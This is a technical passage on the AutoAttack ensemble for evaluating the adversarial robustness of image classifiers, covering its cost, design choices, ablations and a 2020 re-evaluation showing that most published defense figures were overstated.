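In the example, image 1 takes a single pass. Images 2 to 4 take about 200 each, because APGD completes its 100 iterations even if it succeeds on the first. The later successes take about 400 passes for image 5, 1,000 for image 6, 2,600 for image 7 and 5,900 for image 8. Images 9 and 10 take 9,700 each, together about 65% of the roughly 30,000 total.

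The average cost per image therefore depends almost entirely on the measured robust accuracy r:

average passes ≈ 9,700 · r + 200 · (1 − r)

Scionis and colleagues measured the averages for 30 models and found them close to this estimate. A model with 51.1% robust accuracy took 5,073 passes per image (the formula predicts 5,055), and one with 77.1% took 7,566 (predicted 7,525). A model for which the attacks succeeded on every image took only 195.

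Scionis and colleagues object that users can't adjust the amount of computation, either to get an approximate evaluation with less or a better one with more. The first half of the objection is too strong, because the robust accuracy after any stage is already a valid upper bound. A user who only wants to reject a weak defense can therefore stop after the first attack.

### Why two of the attacks are targeted

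For both DLR and FAB, Croce and Hein compared an untargeted attack with five restarts to a targeted attack with nine target classes. Outside MNIST, the targeted version gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models for DLR and 29 of 32 for FAB.

For DLR, the median improvement was about 2.5 points. It was largest on three CIFAR-10 defenses that probably mask their gradients:

| Defense | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR |
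|---|---|---|
| Sensible adversarial learning | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Feature scattering | 48.96% | 37.29% |

A likely reason is that untargeted DLR pushes towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, so several restarts can all push towards the same class. With nine targets, the attack has to try nine classes. As with FAB, the extra runs may explain some of the smaller differences but are unlikely to explain drops of 12 points.

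The exception among the 36 was k-winners-take-all, the discontinuous defense, where the targeted version was 1.1 points worse. On MNIST, targeted DLR was worse on six of nine models, by up to 1.4 points. Croce and Hein accepted this because Square Attack is stronger than both versions on MNIST. They left the cross-entropy attack untargeted.

### The March 2020 version and AutoAttack+

The first version of AutoAttack, from March 2020, used only untargeted attacks: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR and FAB, each with five restarts, followed by Square Attack with 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein switched to the present version in August 2020 because it can handle data sets with many classes and is faster and more accurate, according to the code's documentation, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020).

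Untargeted FAB accounts for most of the difference in computation, because each iteration normally takes one backward pass per class. Five runs of 100 iterations require 5,000 backward passes per image on CIFAR-10 and 500,000 on ImageNet. FAB-T needs about 2,700 on either dataset. A paper from mid-2020 may report an "AutoAttack" figure from the older version, which will usually be slightly higher than the newer version would give.

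The untargeted attacks remain in AutoAttack+, which the user selects with the setting "plus". It runs everything in the March version and then the two targeted attacks. A CIFAR-10 image that no attack fools takes about 17,000 passes, and untargeted FAB again requires too much computation for this version to be practical on ImageNet. A "custom" setting lets the user choose the attacks and the number of restarts. Its results are comparable with standard ones only if the paper presenting them reports those choices.

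### Randomized models and EOT

A randomized model draws new random numbers r each time it classifies an image, so both its output and its gradient vary. An attacker wants an image that the model gets wrong on most draws, and so tries to raise the average loss over r. Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates the gradient of this average by computing the gradient several times at the same image:

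∇ E[L(g_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/20) · Σᵢ ∇L(g_rᵢ(x), y), for i = 1, …, 20

The "rand" version of AutoAttack uses 20 samples, as in the formula. Averaging them divides the standard deviation of the noise by √20, or about 4.5. This greatly helps an l∞ attack, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, because noise can flip that sign. If the true slope for a pixel value is 1 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, a single gradient has the wrong sign 31% of the time, compared with about 1% for the average of 20.

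The "rand" version runs only APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with untargeted DLR, once each. Every iteration takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes, so the two runs together take 8,000 passes per image. Using nine targets would increase the DLR attack alone from 4,000 passes to 36,000. The version leaves out FAB because it does poorly on randomized models. Croce and Hein's experiments also included the adapted Square Attack, which the packaged version omits.

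An adversarial example that fools the model once may fail on the next run, so Croce and Hein classified each candidate five times and, for each image, kept the one the model misclassified most often. In their nine tests, choosing among the attacks this way lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 to 3.8 points compared with APGD on cross-entropy alone.

### The automatic warnings

The standard version isn't reliable for every kind of model, and users don't always know which kind they have. In September 2021, Croce and Hein added automatic checks for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. The checks print warnings but don't correct the result.

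| What the check finds | What may be wrong | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| The output changes when the model sees the same images again | The model is randomized, so single gradients are noisy | Use the "rand" version |
| The outputs look like probabilities | The model applies softmax before returning its scores | Remove the softmax and supply the logits |
| Some gradients are exactly zero | Rounding, or a component without a usable gradient | Rescale the logits, or replace the component with a smooth stand-in (BPDA) |
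| The model runs an optimisation while it classifies | The gradients may not reflect the whole computation | Design an adaptive attack |
| Square Attack defeats images that survived the gradient attacks | Gradient masking | Give Square Attack more queries and restarts, and design an adaptive attack |

It is easy to give AutoAttack a model that outputs softmax probabilities instead of logits, and this error can disable even DLR. If a confident model's probabilities round to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, AutoAttack treats these numbers as logits. DLR contains no softmax, but its gradient must pass through the model's softmax, where it becomes zero, so the loss no longer has the property Croce and Hein designed it to have.

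On MNIST, the Square Attack warning is weaker evidence of masked gradients, because Square Attack beats the gradient attacks on nearly all models, including ordinary adversarially trained ones.

### Which parts change the result

Melis and colleagues tested the parts of AutoAttack separately on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used three adversarially trained models (two convolutional networks and a vision transformer) and a k-winners-take-all network. The table shows robust accuracy at an l∞ bound of 8/255 as they added the attacks one by one.

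| Attacks used | WideResNet | PreActResNet | Vision transformer | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 71.4% | 61.2% | 60.0% | 34.4% |
| + APGD, targeted DLR | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 23.3% |
| + FAB-T | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.0% | 23.3% |
| + Square Attack | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.0% | 13.7% |

On the three adversarially trained models, FAB-T and Square Attack together defeated at most one image out of 1,000 that the two APGD attacks had not. They also took most of the running time. On the WideResNet, the two APGD attacks took 556 seconds and the full sequence took 2,452 seconds. Under the l2 norm, FAB-T and Square Attack defeated no additional images on any of the three models.

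Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and keeping the full ensemble for suspected gradient masking. But evaluators often don't know in advance whether a new defense masks its gradients. Leaving out Square Attack would have raised the measured accuracy of k-winners-take-all by almost 10 points and removed the main sign that something was wrong. Running only the APGD attacks makes sense for comparing variants of a well-understood method, but not as the only test of a new one.

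Random starting points usually changed the result by 0.1 points (one image) or less, and not always in the same direction. The attack already varies its path by using nine targets, so random starts are less necessary.

The study's finding that EOT adds little is barely relevant to the "rand" version. Averaging 20 gradients should multiply the number of passes APGD makes by about 20, but switching EOT on raised it by less than 1% in these experiments, so they can't have used 20 samples. The models were also deterministic, so every sample would have given the same gradient and averaging would have had no effect.

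FAB-T is the easiest of the four attacks to drop. In 2020 it was the best single attack on a few models, including both versions of bilateral adversarial training. On the first version it left 31.19% robust accuracy, compared with 33.61% for targeted APGD and 29.35% for the ensemble. Dropping FAB-T would have raised the ensemble's figure by at most 4.3 points on that model, and those models probably mask their gradients.

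In 2026, Scionis and colleagues built ensembles from a pool of seven minimal-norm attacks, using a program that repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack improved the result most per pass. The resulting ensembles contain neither FAB nor Square Attack. With 12,000 passes per image, they matched or beat AutoAttack at the usual bounds on 13 of 30 models under l∞ and on 29 of 30 under l2. On the 13 models that the program had not used to choose the attacks, AutoAttack was better by 0.2 points on average under l∞ and worse by 1.5 under l2.

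AutoAttack fell behind under l2 mainly on models trained for a different norm. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained for l2, the two ensembles differed by at most 0.1 points. FAB therefore seems replaceable, but Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool, which has no gradient-free attack, can't faithfully evaluate models with masked gradients.

Other researchers shorten the evaluation to save computation. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, dropped FAB, cut the APGD runs from 100 steps to 40, and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images. This gave robust accuracies about 0.5 points higher than the standard evaluation. Wang attributes the difference to borderline images that the shorter attack misses. The smaller test set may also have contributed, because with 2,500 images the sampling error for a model with 70% robust accuracy is about 0.8 points.

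Wang argues that the difference doesn't affect comparisons, since all the models in the study were tested with the same settings. That holds only if the shorter attack overstates every model's robustness equally. Wang's defense is discontinuous and compares each image with others in the same batch, so it may well be harder to attack in 40 steps than the ordinary models it builds on. Wang attacked smooth substitutes for the defense to reduce this problem. Even so, the smallest improvement reported for the defense, 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, is no larger than the error introduced by the shortened evaluation.

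## The 2020 re-evaluation of about fifty published models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on models from 35 papers, most of them presented at machine learning and computer vision conferences in 2019 and 2020, and compared the results with the robust accuracies the papers reported. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy for 48 of the 49 deterministic models. The median drop was 3.9 percentage points, but eight models dropped by more than 30.

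### The sample and the procedure

The sample is mostly CIFAR-10 models. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of photographs with a hundred classes.

| Data set | Norm and bound | Deterministic models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 or 0.031 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | l∞, 4/255 or 0.02 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | l∞, 8/255 | 2 |
| MNIST | l∞, 0.3 | 9 |
| ImageNet | l∞, 4/255 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 5 |
| ImageNet | l2, 3 | 1 |

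That makes 43 models for l∞ and six for l2. Croce and Hein also tested six randomized CIFAR-10 models, three of them at two bounds, which added nine evaluations.

Croce and Hein downloaded 42 of the 49 deterministic models, obtained four from the defenses' authors, and retrained three using the authors' code. Some authors did not reply or could not supply a model or code, so the sample leaves out their defenses. Two of the papers, on adversarial interpolation and sensible adversarial learning, were rejected conference submissions.

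Croce and Hein tested each model with the perturbation bound from its original paper. They ran the standard version of AutoAttack with the same settings on every deterministic model, using the whole test set, or 1,000 validation images for ImageNet. They also ran each of the four attacks separately on all the images.

The reported figures are less uniform. In their code's documentation, Croce and Hein warn that some may come from a subset of the test images, or from a different model trained with the same defense. For Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, they list a reported accuracy of 47.04%, but the original paper reports 45.8% against a 20-step attack. Measured from the lower figure, the fall would be 1.8 points instead of 3.0. If a paper used only 1,000 images, a figure near 50% would have a standard error of 1.6 points from sampling alone. A fall of a point or two is therefore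 weak evidence that the original attack was poor, but using a subset or a different model could not plausibly produce a fall of 30 points.

### How far the figures fell

| Change from the reported figure | Models |
|---|---|
| Rise of 0.03 points | 1 |
| Fall of less than 1 point | 4 |
| Fall of 1 to 5 points | 23 |
| Fall of 5 to 10 points | 8 |
| Fall of 10 to 30 points | 5 |
| Fall of more than 30 points | 8 |

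The mean fall is 10.6 points, much higher than the median, because the 13 models that fell by more than 10 points account for over three quarters of the total. (For one MNIST model, the published table prints a fall of 2.42 points although the two accuracies beside it differ by 1.05. The median is the same with either number.)

The 13 models with large falls come from ten papers. Twelve are CIFAR-10 models for l∞, and the other is an MNIST model. Under AutoAttack, six of the 13 had about 1% robust accuracy or less, and the other seven had between 18% and 44%. Robust accuracy fell by between 1 and 7 points on the remaining eight MNIST models. Under l2, the largest fall was 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.8 on ImageNet.

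The only model whose robust accuracy did not fall comes from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019). AutoAttack measured 52.84%, compared with a reported 52.81%, a difference of three images out of 10,000. Qin and colleagues had used a variant of PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per image. At two passes through the network per step, this is more than seven times the computation that AutoAttack spends on an image that survives all four attacks.

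### Ten models and four attacks

The next table shows the robust accuracy of ten models under each attack. All are CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 except the last, which is an MNIST model at 0.3.

| Defense | Unaltered images | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB-T | Square Attack | Ensemble | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with unlabelled data | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
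| Adversarial training (Mądry) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Restricted hidden features | 89.16% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% | 32.32% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| New loss, no adversarial training | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| New loss, adversarial training | 80.89% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 44.06% | 49.73% | 43.48% | 55.0% |
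| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, first model | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second model | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Kernel mapping (MNIST) | 98.86% | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 64.25% |

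The first two rows are typical of adversarially trained models. The three gradient-based attacks give similar results, Square Attack is 5 to 9 points weaker, and the ensemble is barely stronger than targeted DLR alone.

The small advantage of targeted DLR over cross-entropy has different sources in the two models. On the model trained with unlabelled data, APGD with five restarts reduced robust accuracy to 61.5% with cross-entropy and 60.6% with untargeted DLR. Using nine targets lowered it to 59.5%, so the change of loss and the use of targets contributed about equally. On Mądry's model, untargeted DLR was 1.5 points weaker than cross-entropy with the same number of restarts, so the improvement came entirely from using nine targets.

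### Attacks that stopped too early

APGD with the existing cross-entropy loss was enough to show that two defenses in the table were less robust than reported. Robust accuracy under this attack was 8.16% for the model with restricted hidden features, compared with a reported 32.32%, and 2.06% for the model with Jacobian regularisation, compared with a reported 15.5%.

*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) trains a classifier so that the gradient of its loss with respect to the image looks like a natural image. A second network learns to tell these gradients from real images, and the classifier learns to fool it. The original evaluation used PGD with 5, 10 and 20 steps, which left accuracies of 50.0%, 27.6% and 15.5%. Accuracy nearly halved with each doubling of the steps, so there was no reason to expect it to stop falling at 20. Croce and Hein retrained the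 model and ran ordinary PGD for 100 iterations with five restarts, which left 1.9%. Accuracy on unaltered images was 93.8% for their copy and 93.9% for the original.

The original paper included a check for gradient masking. Adversarial examples made on an adversarially trained network were much weaker than white-box PGD, so the paper concluded that the defense did not depend on masked gradients. This was reasonable, since the gradients do lead PGD to adversarial examples, but the check could not show that 20 PGD steps were too few.

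Square Attack and FAB-T both did badly on the Jacobian model. FAB-T may have estimated the distance to the decision boundary incorrectly. Square Attack may have done badly because the training procedure adds random noise of up to ε to every pixel value, which could have made the model robust to Square Attack's crude changes but not to carefully directed ones. In the same paper, a network trained only with such noise kept 67.4% accuracy against a one-step attack but 7.5% against 20 steps of PGD.

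*Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the defense in the third row of the table. It adds a training loss that pulls the features of each class, at several layers of the network, towards a learned centre for that class. Ordinary PGD with 100 iterations found most of the adversarial examples on this model even with small steps, and more with large ones. FAB-T was slightly stronger than targeted DLR. The model's accuracy under Square Attack was higher than the robust accuracy the paper had reported.

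Tramèr and colleagues found the same mistake in another defense from the sample, an ensemble of three networks trained to give diverse predictions. The original evaluation used ten PGD steps of ε/10, which together can move a pixel value by at most ε, half the width of its allowed range. At ε = 0.01, tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. More iterations reduced it further, to 20% with 50 and 10% with 250. Croce and Hein tested two versions of the defense at ε = 0.02. APGD with cross-entropy reduced their accuracy from the reported 34.0% and 30.4% to 5.0% and 0.2%, and the full AutoAttack ensemble reduced it to 1.0% and 0.0%.

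### Logits that disable cross-entropy

The two "new loss" models come from *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The method fixes a centre for each class before training, then trains the network to place each image's features close to the centre of its class. The logits are the negated distances to the centres, so the model predicts the class with the nearest centre.

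For the version without adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200. In single precision, the entire cross-entropy gradient becomes zero once this gap reaches 104, so APGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy very little, to 89.48%. Targeted DLR and FAB-T don't depend on the scale of the logits, and each reduced accuracy to zero. Square Attack also avoided the zero gradients, but it left accuracy at 35.82% after its 5,000 queries.

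The original paper's tables report PGD on the defense's own loss instead of cross-entropy. Its untargeted attack moved the features away from the correct centre, and its targeted attack moved them towards the centre of one chosen wrong class. Both attacks are weak because moving away from one centre does not necessarily bring the features closer to another, and the chosen class may not be the easiest to reach. Tramèr and colleagues aimed at the centre of every wrong class in turn, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at a bound of 0.031. AutoAttack obtained a similar result with a general-purpose loss.

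Adversarial training made the new-loss model substantially more robust, but AutoAttack showed that the reported figure was still 11.5 points too high. The original paper had reported 55.0% for this model under 50 steps of PGD and 53.9% for an adversarially trained network with the ordinary loss. The claimed advantage of 1.1 points was about a tenth of that error. Croce and Hein did not test the comparison network, so their results don't show whether the new loss helped at all.

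On the MNIST model, the cross-entropy attack was again the only one of the four to fail. *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations* (Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues, 2019) passed the network's features through radial basis functions, which respond to the distance from a learned point, to separate the classes more cleanly. The margin loss had reduced this model's accuracy to 0% in the PGD experiments, so cross-entropy was at fault. Croce and Hein did not report this model's logits, so it is unclear whether rounding was the cause. The fall of 64.25 points is the largest in the study, but it is the difference between the original paper's figure and a retrained model's.

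### Gradients dominated by the correct class

For adversarial interpolation and bilateral adversarial training, the cross-entropy attack and Square Attack each gave an accuracy roughly twice the true value or more. Results were similar for feature scattering and sensible adversarial learning. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang et al., 2020) offers an explanation that does not involve gradients becoming zero.

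The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two parts, one that raises the highest wrong logit and one that lowers the correct logit. If the parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the larger one determines the attack's direction. Suppose an attacker can move a single pixel value left or right, and a small step to the right lowers the correct logit by 3 and the wrong logit by 1. The margin loss rises by 2, so the attack goes right. But further right, both logits may level off before the wrong one overtakes the correct one, while further left, the wrong logit may climb far enough to change the decision. The attack would miss that change because its first step went right.

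Ma and colleagues tested this on four CIFAR-10 models, one from each of these defenses, by running 20 steps of PGD on each part of the loss separately. On all four, raising the wrong logit alone worked better than the full margin loss. It worked worse on an ordinary adversarially trained model, as one would expect. PGD with cross-entropy did about as well as an attack that only lowered the correct logit, which suggests the correct logit dominated the cross-entropy gradient.

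Ma and colleagues identify label smoothing as a major cause. Ordinary training sets a target probability of 100% for the correct class. Label smoothing divides some of that probability equally among the wrong classes, which encourages the network to keep their logits equal. These logits then respond only weakly to changes in the image. Adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training all use label smoothing. Sensible adversarial learning instead stops altering a training image once the loss passes a threshold, which they suspect has a similar effect.

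To test the explanation, they adversarially trained the same architecture with and without label smoothing. Accuracy under PGD was 45.3% without it and 51.2% with it. Under a stronger attack that optimizes the two parts of the loss separately before combining them, accuracy was 44.7% without it and 44.5% with it. Label smoothing had therefore raised accuracy under PGD by almost 6 points without making the model more robust.

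The problem would have been easy to miss when these defenses were published. Ma and colleagues checked the four models for the warning signs of masked gradients listed by Athalye and colleagues and found none, even after trying 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed.

More computation with the same loss didn't help much either. On the adversarial interpolation model, running PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered accuracy only from 72.5% to 70.7%.

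Croce and Hein's results contain one of the warning signs, because a black-box attack did better than a white-box one. Square Attack beat APGD with cross-entropy by 4.5 points on adversarial interpolation and by 2.9 on the second bilateral model. But these differences are small compared with how far both attacks were from the true accuracy. Square Attack avoids misleading gradients, but it accepts a change only if the margin loss rises, so it can still follow the margin in an unhelpful direction. Ma and colleagues found evidence of this with their own black-box attack, whose success rate rose by 11 to 17 points when it optimized the two parts of the margin separately.

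Targeted DLR exposed these models, and Croce and Hein's other experiments show roughly how much each of its features contributed:

| Attack | Adversarial interpolation | Bilateral, second model |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, margin loss, step of ε/10 | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| APGD, margin loss | 64.4% | 63.8% |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 37.5% | 29.7% |
| Full ensemble | 36.5% | 26.9% |

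The automatic step size lowered accuracy by about 3 points, switching to the DLR loss lowered it by 15 and 27 points, and using nine targets lowered it by another 12 and 7 points. Ma and colleagues' experiments support the view that targets alone are not enough. On adversarial interpolation, accuracy was still 66.3% under PGD with the margin loss and a separate attack on each wrong class.

The formula for DLR suggests why it does so much better than the margin loss on these models. On a correctly classified image, a small increase in the correct logit z₍₁₎ changes untargeted DLR at the rate

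−(z₍₂₎ − z₍₃₎) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)²

If the wrong logits are almost equal, z₍₂₎ − z₍₃₎ is close to zero and the correct logit has almost no influence on the gradient. With logits of 5, 3 and 2.9, for example, the correct logit's weight is only −0.02, compared with 0.48 for the runner-up and −0.45 for the third logit. Label smoothing is meant to make the wrong logits equal, so when it works, DLR suppresses the dominant part of the gradient. This would be a useful side effect of a loss that Croce and Hein designed to withstand rescaling.

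FAB-T was the best single attack on both bilateral models, and leaving the allowed set may have helped it. Ma and colleagues observed that the imbalance shrinks during FAB's first steps, which go outside the allowed set, and tends to grow again as FAB brings the change back within the bound.

### How dependable each attack was

The next table compares the four attacks on all 49 deterministic models. An attack's shortfall on a model is the model's robust accuracy under that attack minus its lowest robust accuracy under any of the four.

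| Attack | Best or tied for best | Lower than the reported figure | Shortfall above 10 points | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 0 models | 30 models | 10 models | 89.5 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 35 | 45 | 1 | 11.9 |
| FAB-T | 6 | 39 | 2 | 58.8 |
| Square Attack | 10 | 16 | more than 20 | 88.5 |

These counts come from the published results for individual models. For the third column, the paper's text gives 21 for cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack, but those results give 30 and 16.

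Square Attack fell furthest short on the version of the diverse ensemble without adversarial training, where it left robust accuracy at 88.55% and targeted DLR reduced it to 0.01%. This shortfall is almost as large as the worst one for cross-entropy. Croce and Hein report these results in their appendix, although they give Square Attack's largest shortfall as 70 points, on the Jacobian defense.

Targeted DLR had its largest shortfall on k-winners-take-all, the discontinuous defense, where Square Attack was stronger. On the other 48 models, it came within 5.6 points of the best attack, and within 2.5 points if the MNIST models are excluded. It is the best choice for an evaluator who can run only one of the four attacks. Using it alone, Croce and Hein would have lowered the reported robust accuracy of 45 models, including all 13 with large drops.

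APGD with cross-entropy was never the best of the four attacks on a deterministic model, even though it is the most similar to the PGD attack that most of the original papers had used. It still came within 10 points of the best attack on 39 of the 49 models.

### Randomized models

AutoAttack also gave a lower robust accuracy than reported in all nine evaluations of randomized models, by more than 10 percentage points in seven of them. Its results varied little over five runs, with standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.85 points.

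| Model | l∞ bound | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, untargeted DLR | Ensemble | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized ensemble of networks | 8/255 | 48.8% | 49.4% | 45.6% | 51.5% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 30.1% | 31.9% | 26.3% | 52.8% |
| ME-Net, ordinary training | 8/255 | 21.5% | 24.3% | 18.2% | 40.8% |
| JEM-10 | 8/255 | 11.7% | 15.9% | 9.9% | 47.6% |
| JEM-1 | 8/255 | 9.2% | 13.9% | 8.2% | 41.8% |
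| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 7.2% | 12.6% | 6.4% | 19.8% |
| JEM-10 | 4/255 | 49.1% | 52.6% | 48.0% | 72.6% |
| JEM-1 | 4/255 | 46.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% | 67.1% |
| JEM-0 | 4/255 | 43.0% | 47.7% | 42.6% | 50.8% |

ME-Net is a defense that reconstructs each image before classifying it. Croce and Hein tested it on only 1,000 images because it is slow to run.

The three JEM models are variants of one energy-based classifier, a network trained to model the images as well as their labels. The original paper showed their robust accuracy only as curves, so Croce and Hein estimated the reported figures from tables in a later version. These estimates are less exact than the other reported figures. At 8/255, the reported accuracies of JEM-10 and JEM-0 differed by almost 28 points, and AutoAttack reduced the difference to 3.6 points. An error of a few points in the estimates would still leave a large reduction. The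 adversarial examples used against JEM-10 were made on JEM-0, and examples made directly on JEM-10 might have lowered its accuracy further.

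## What the re-evaluation showed and what it did not

The 2020 results are close to conclusive evidence that published robustness figures were too high. It is less clear from them which defenses were based on ideas that don't work. The results can't establish that AutoAttack's own figures are correct, although two MNIST models allow a partial check.

### Reported figures were too high

Anyone can verify an adversarial example by checking that it lies within the perturbation bound and that the model misclassifies it. So if AutoAttack gives a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for the same model and images, the reported figure was too high. This conclusion is open to doubt only where the model or the images differed.

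Some of the original papers used a subset of the test images, so sampling error may account for some of the smaller falls. It can't explain why 48 of 49 figures fell, because it is as likely to raise a figure as to lower it. Two standard errors for a sample of 1,000 images are at most about 3.2 points, and 27 of the 48 falls are larger than that. On ImageNet, Croce and Hein used only 1,000 images, so their figures have a standard error of about 1.4 points, but the two falls there were 5.8 and 6.8 points.

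Retraining can also bias the comparison, since a poor copy of a model exaggerates the fall and an unusually good one understates it. Two of the three retrained models and both models from rejected conference submissions are among the 13 that fell by more than 10 points. Including the rejected submissions makes published work look worse than it was. Without these five models, nine of the remaining 44 still fell by more than 10 points, and the median fall was 3.6 points instead of 3.9.

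The estimated figures for the randomized JEM models could err in either direction, but they don't affect the 49 deterministic models.

The sample probably makes the field look better than it was, because it leaves out the defenses that Croce and Hein couldn't obtain. Researchers who doubt their own defense have less reason to share it, so the missing ones may have been weaker than average. This is a guess, because researchers also lose code or stop answering messages for unrelated reasons.

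AutoAttack may also have had a slight advantage on this sample, because Croce and Hein compared the targeted and untargeted attacks on these same models before choosing between them. The ensemble might therefore do less well on unfamiliar defenses. The effect is probably small, since the earlier version with five restarts per attack, whose result is still given in the paper's introduction, had already lowered all but two of the reported figures.

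### Which defenses did not work

AutoAttack left six of the 13 models with about 1% robust accuracy or less, so they are hardly more robust than a network with no defense. This doesn't prove that the ideas behind the defenses are worthless. Croce and Hein did not measure what each defense contributes, which would require training a second network that is identical except for the defense.

The other seven models kept between 18% and 44%. They may well have some robustness, though much less than their papers reported. Five of them classify between 90% and 93% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 87% for Mądry's adversarially trained model, so they may have traded some robustness for ordinary accuracy.

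Large falls mostly occurred where the cross-entropy attack was far weaker than the full ensemble:

| Robust accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy | Fell by 10 points or less, or rose | Fell by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of the ensemble | 35 models | 4 models |
| More than 10 points above the ensemble | 1 model | 9 models |

The 35 models in the first row include most of the adversarially trained ones. Their papers typically overstated robust accuracy by a few points, usually because the attacks worked but missed some adversarial examples. Robust accuracy fell much further for the four models beside them, although cross-entropy worked on them too. Their original evaluations had used too few steps or steps that were too small. The only model in the second row with a small fall is the CIFAR-10 model of Atzmon and colleagues, whose original evaluation already included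 the margin loss.

The table shows where the failures are but doesn't explain all of them. AutoAttack changes the loss, step size, number of steps and target classes at once, so a lower figure doesn't show which change mattered. The separate experiments sometimes narrow down the cause. For example, one CIFAR-10 model was trained with max-margin adversarial training, which tries to push the decision boundary away from each training image. APGD with five restarts left it with 49.4% robust accuracy using cross-entropy, and 50.3% using either the margin loss or untargeted DLR. Targeted DLR lowered this to 41.7%. Targeting must therefore account for most of the attack's improvement, but Croce and Hein did not investigate why this model is so sensitive to it.

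AutoAttack can show that a cause needs investigating, but it can't identify the cause. That usually takes an experiment that changes one thing at a time, as Ma and colleagues' test of label smoothing did.

### Two MNIST models with a certificate

For one of the MNIST models, Croce and Hein cite a certified robust accuracy of 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so the true value lies between these two figures, which differ by 0.64 points, or 64 of the 10,000 test images. The reported 96.38% was therefore between 2.42 and 3.06 points too high.

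The model's training method comes from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). That paper lists slightly different models with at most 92.98% certified accuracy at this bound, so the certified figure of 93.32% relies on Croce and Hein's citation.

A second MNIST model in the study allows the same check. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports a certified accuracy of 91.95% for a model whose accuracy on unaltered images and under the paper's own attack matches that of the model Croce and Hein tested.

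| Robust accuracy at an l∞ bound of 0.3 | First model | Model of Gowal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Originally reported | 96.38% | 93.88% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 95.32% | 94.79% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 94.88% | 93.93% |
| FAB-T | 96.84% | 97.03% |
| Square Attack | 93.97% | 92.88% |
| Full ensemble | 93.96% | 92.83% |
| Certified | 93.32% | 91.95% |

Some of the second window's 0.88-point width may come from the certificate. Gowal and colleagues ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes per image before falling back on a method that needed less computation, and they counted any image that neither method could settle as not robust.

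Both checks support AutoAttack, but almost entirely because of Square Attack. On the first model, no gradient-based attack alone came within 1.5 points of the certified figure, and FAB-T did worse than the original evaluation. The result is therefore little evidence about AutoAttack's accuracy on CIFAR-10, where it relies mainly on APGD.

### Why most models have no such window

Certification has to cover every image within the bound. Interval bound propagation, the method Gowal and colleagues used in training, does this by tracking the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take. For a linear layer with weights W and offset b, it updates the midpoints μ and half-widths r of these intervals as follows:

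μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The method then applies the activation function to both ends of each interval. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class is still above the highest possible logit of every other class, no adversarial example exists.

The bounds are valid but can be very loose, because the method does not track how units depend on each other. Suppose one layer computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes a + b, which always equals 2x₁. If each input can vary by 1 in either direction, a + b can vary by 2. But a and b can each vary by 2, and the method adds these ranges as if they were independent, so it allows the sum to vary by 4. Over many layers, such errors can make the bounds useless unless training keeps them small. Exact solvers avoid these errors, but in the worst case they must check an enormous number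 of combinations. Gowal and colleagues could not certify their own adversarially trained MNIST networks beyond trivial bounds within the time limit.

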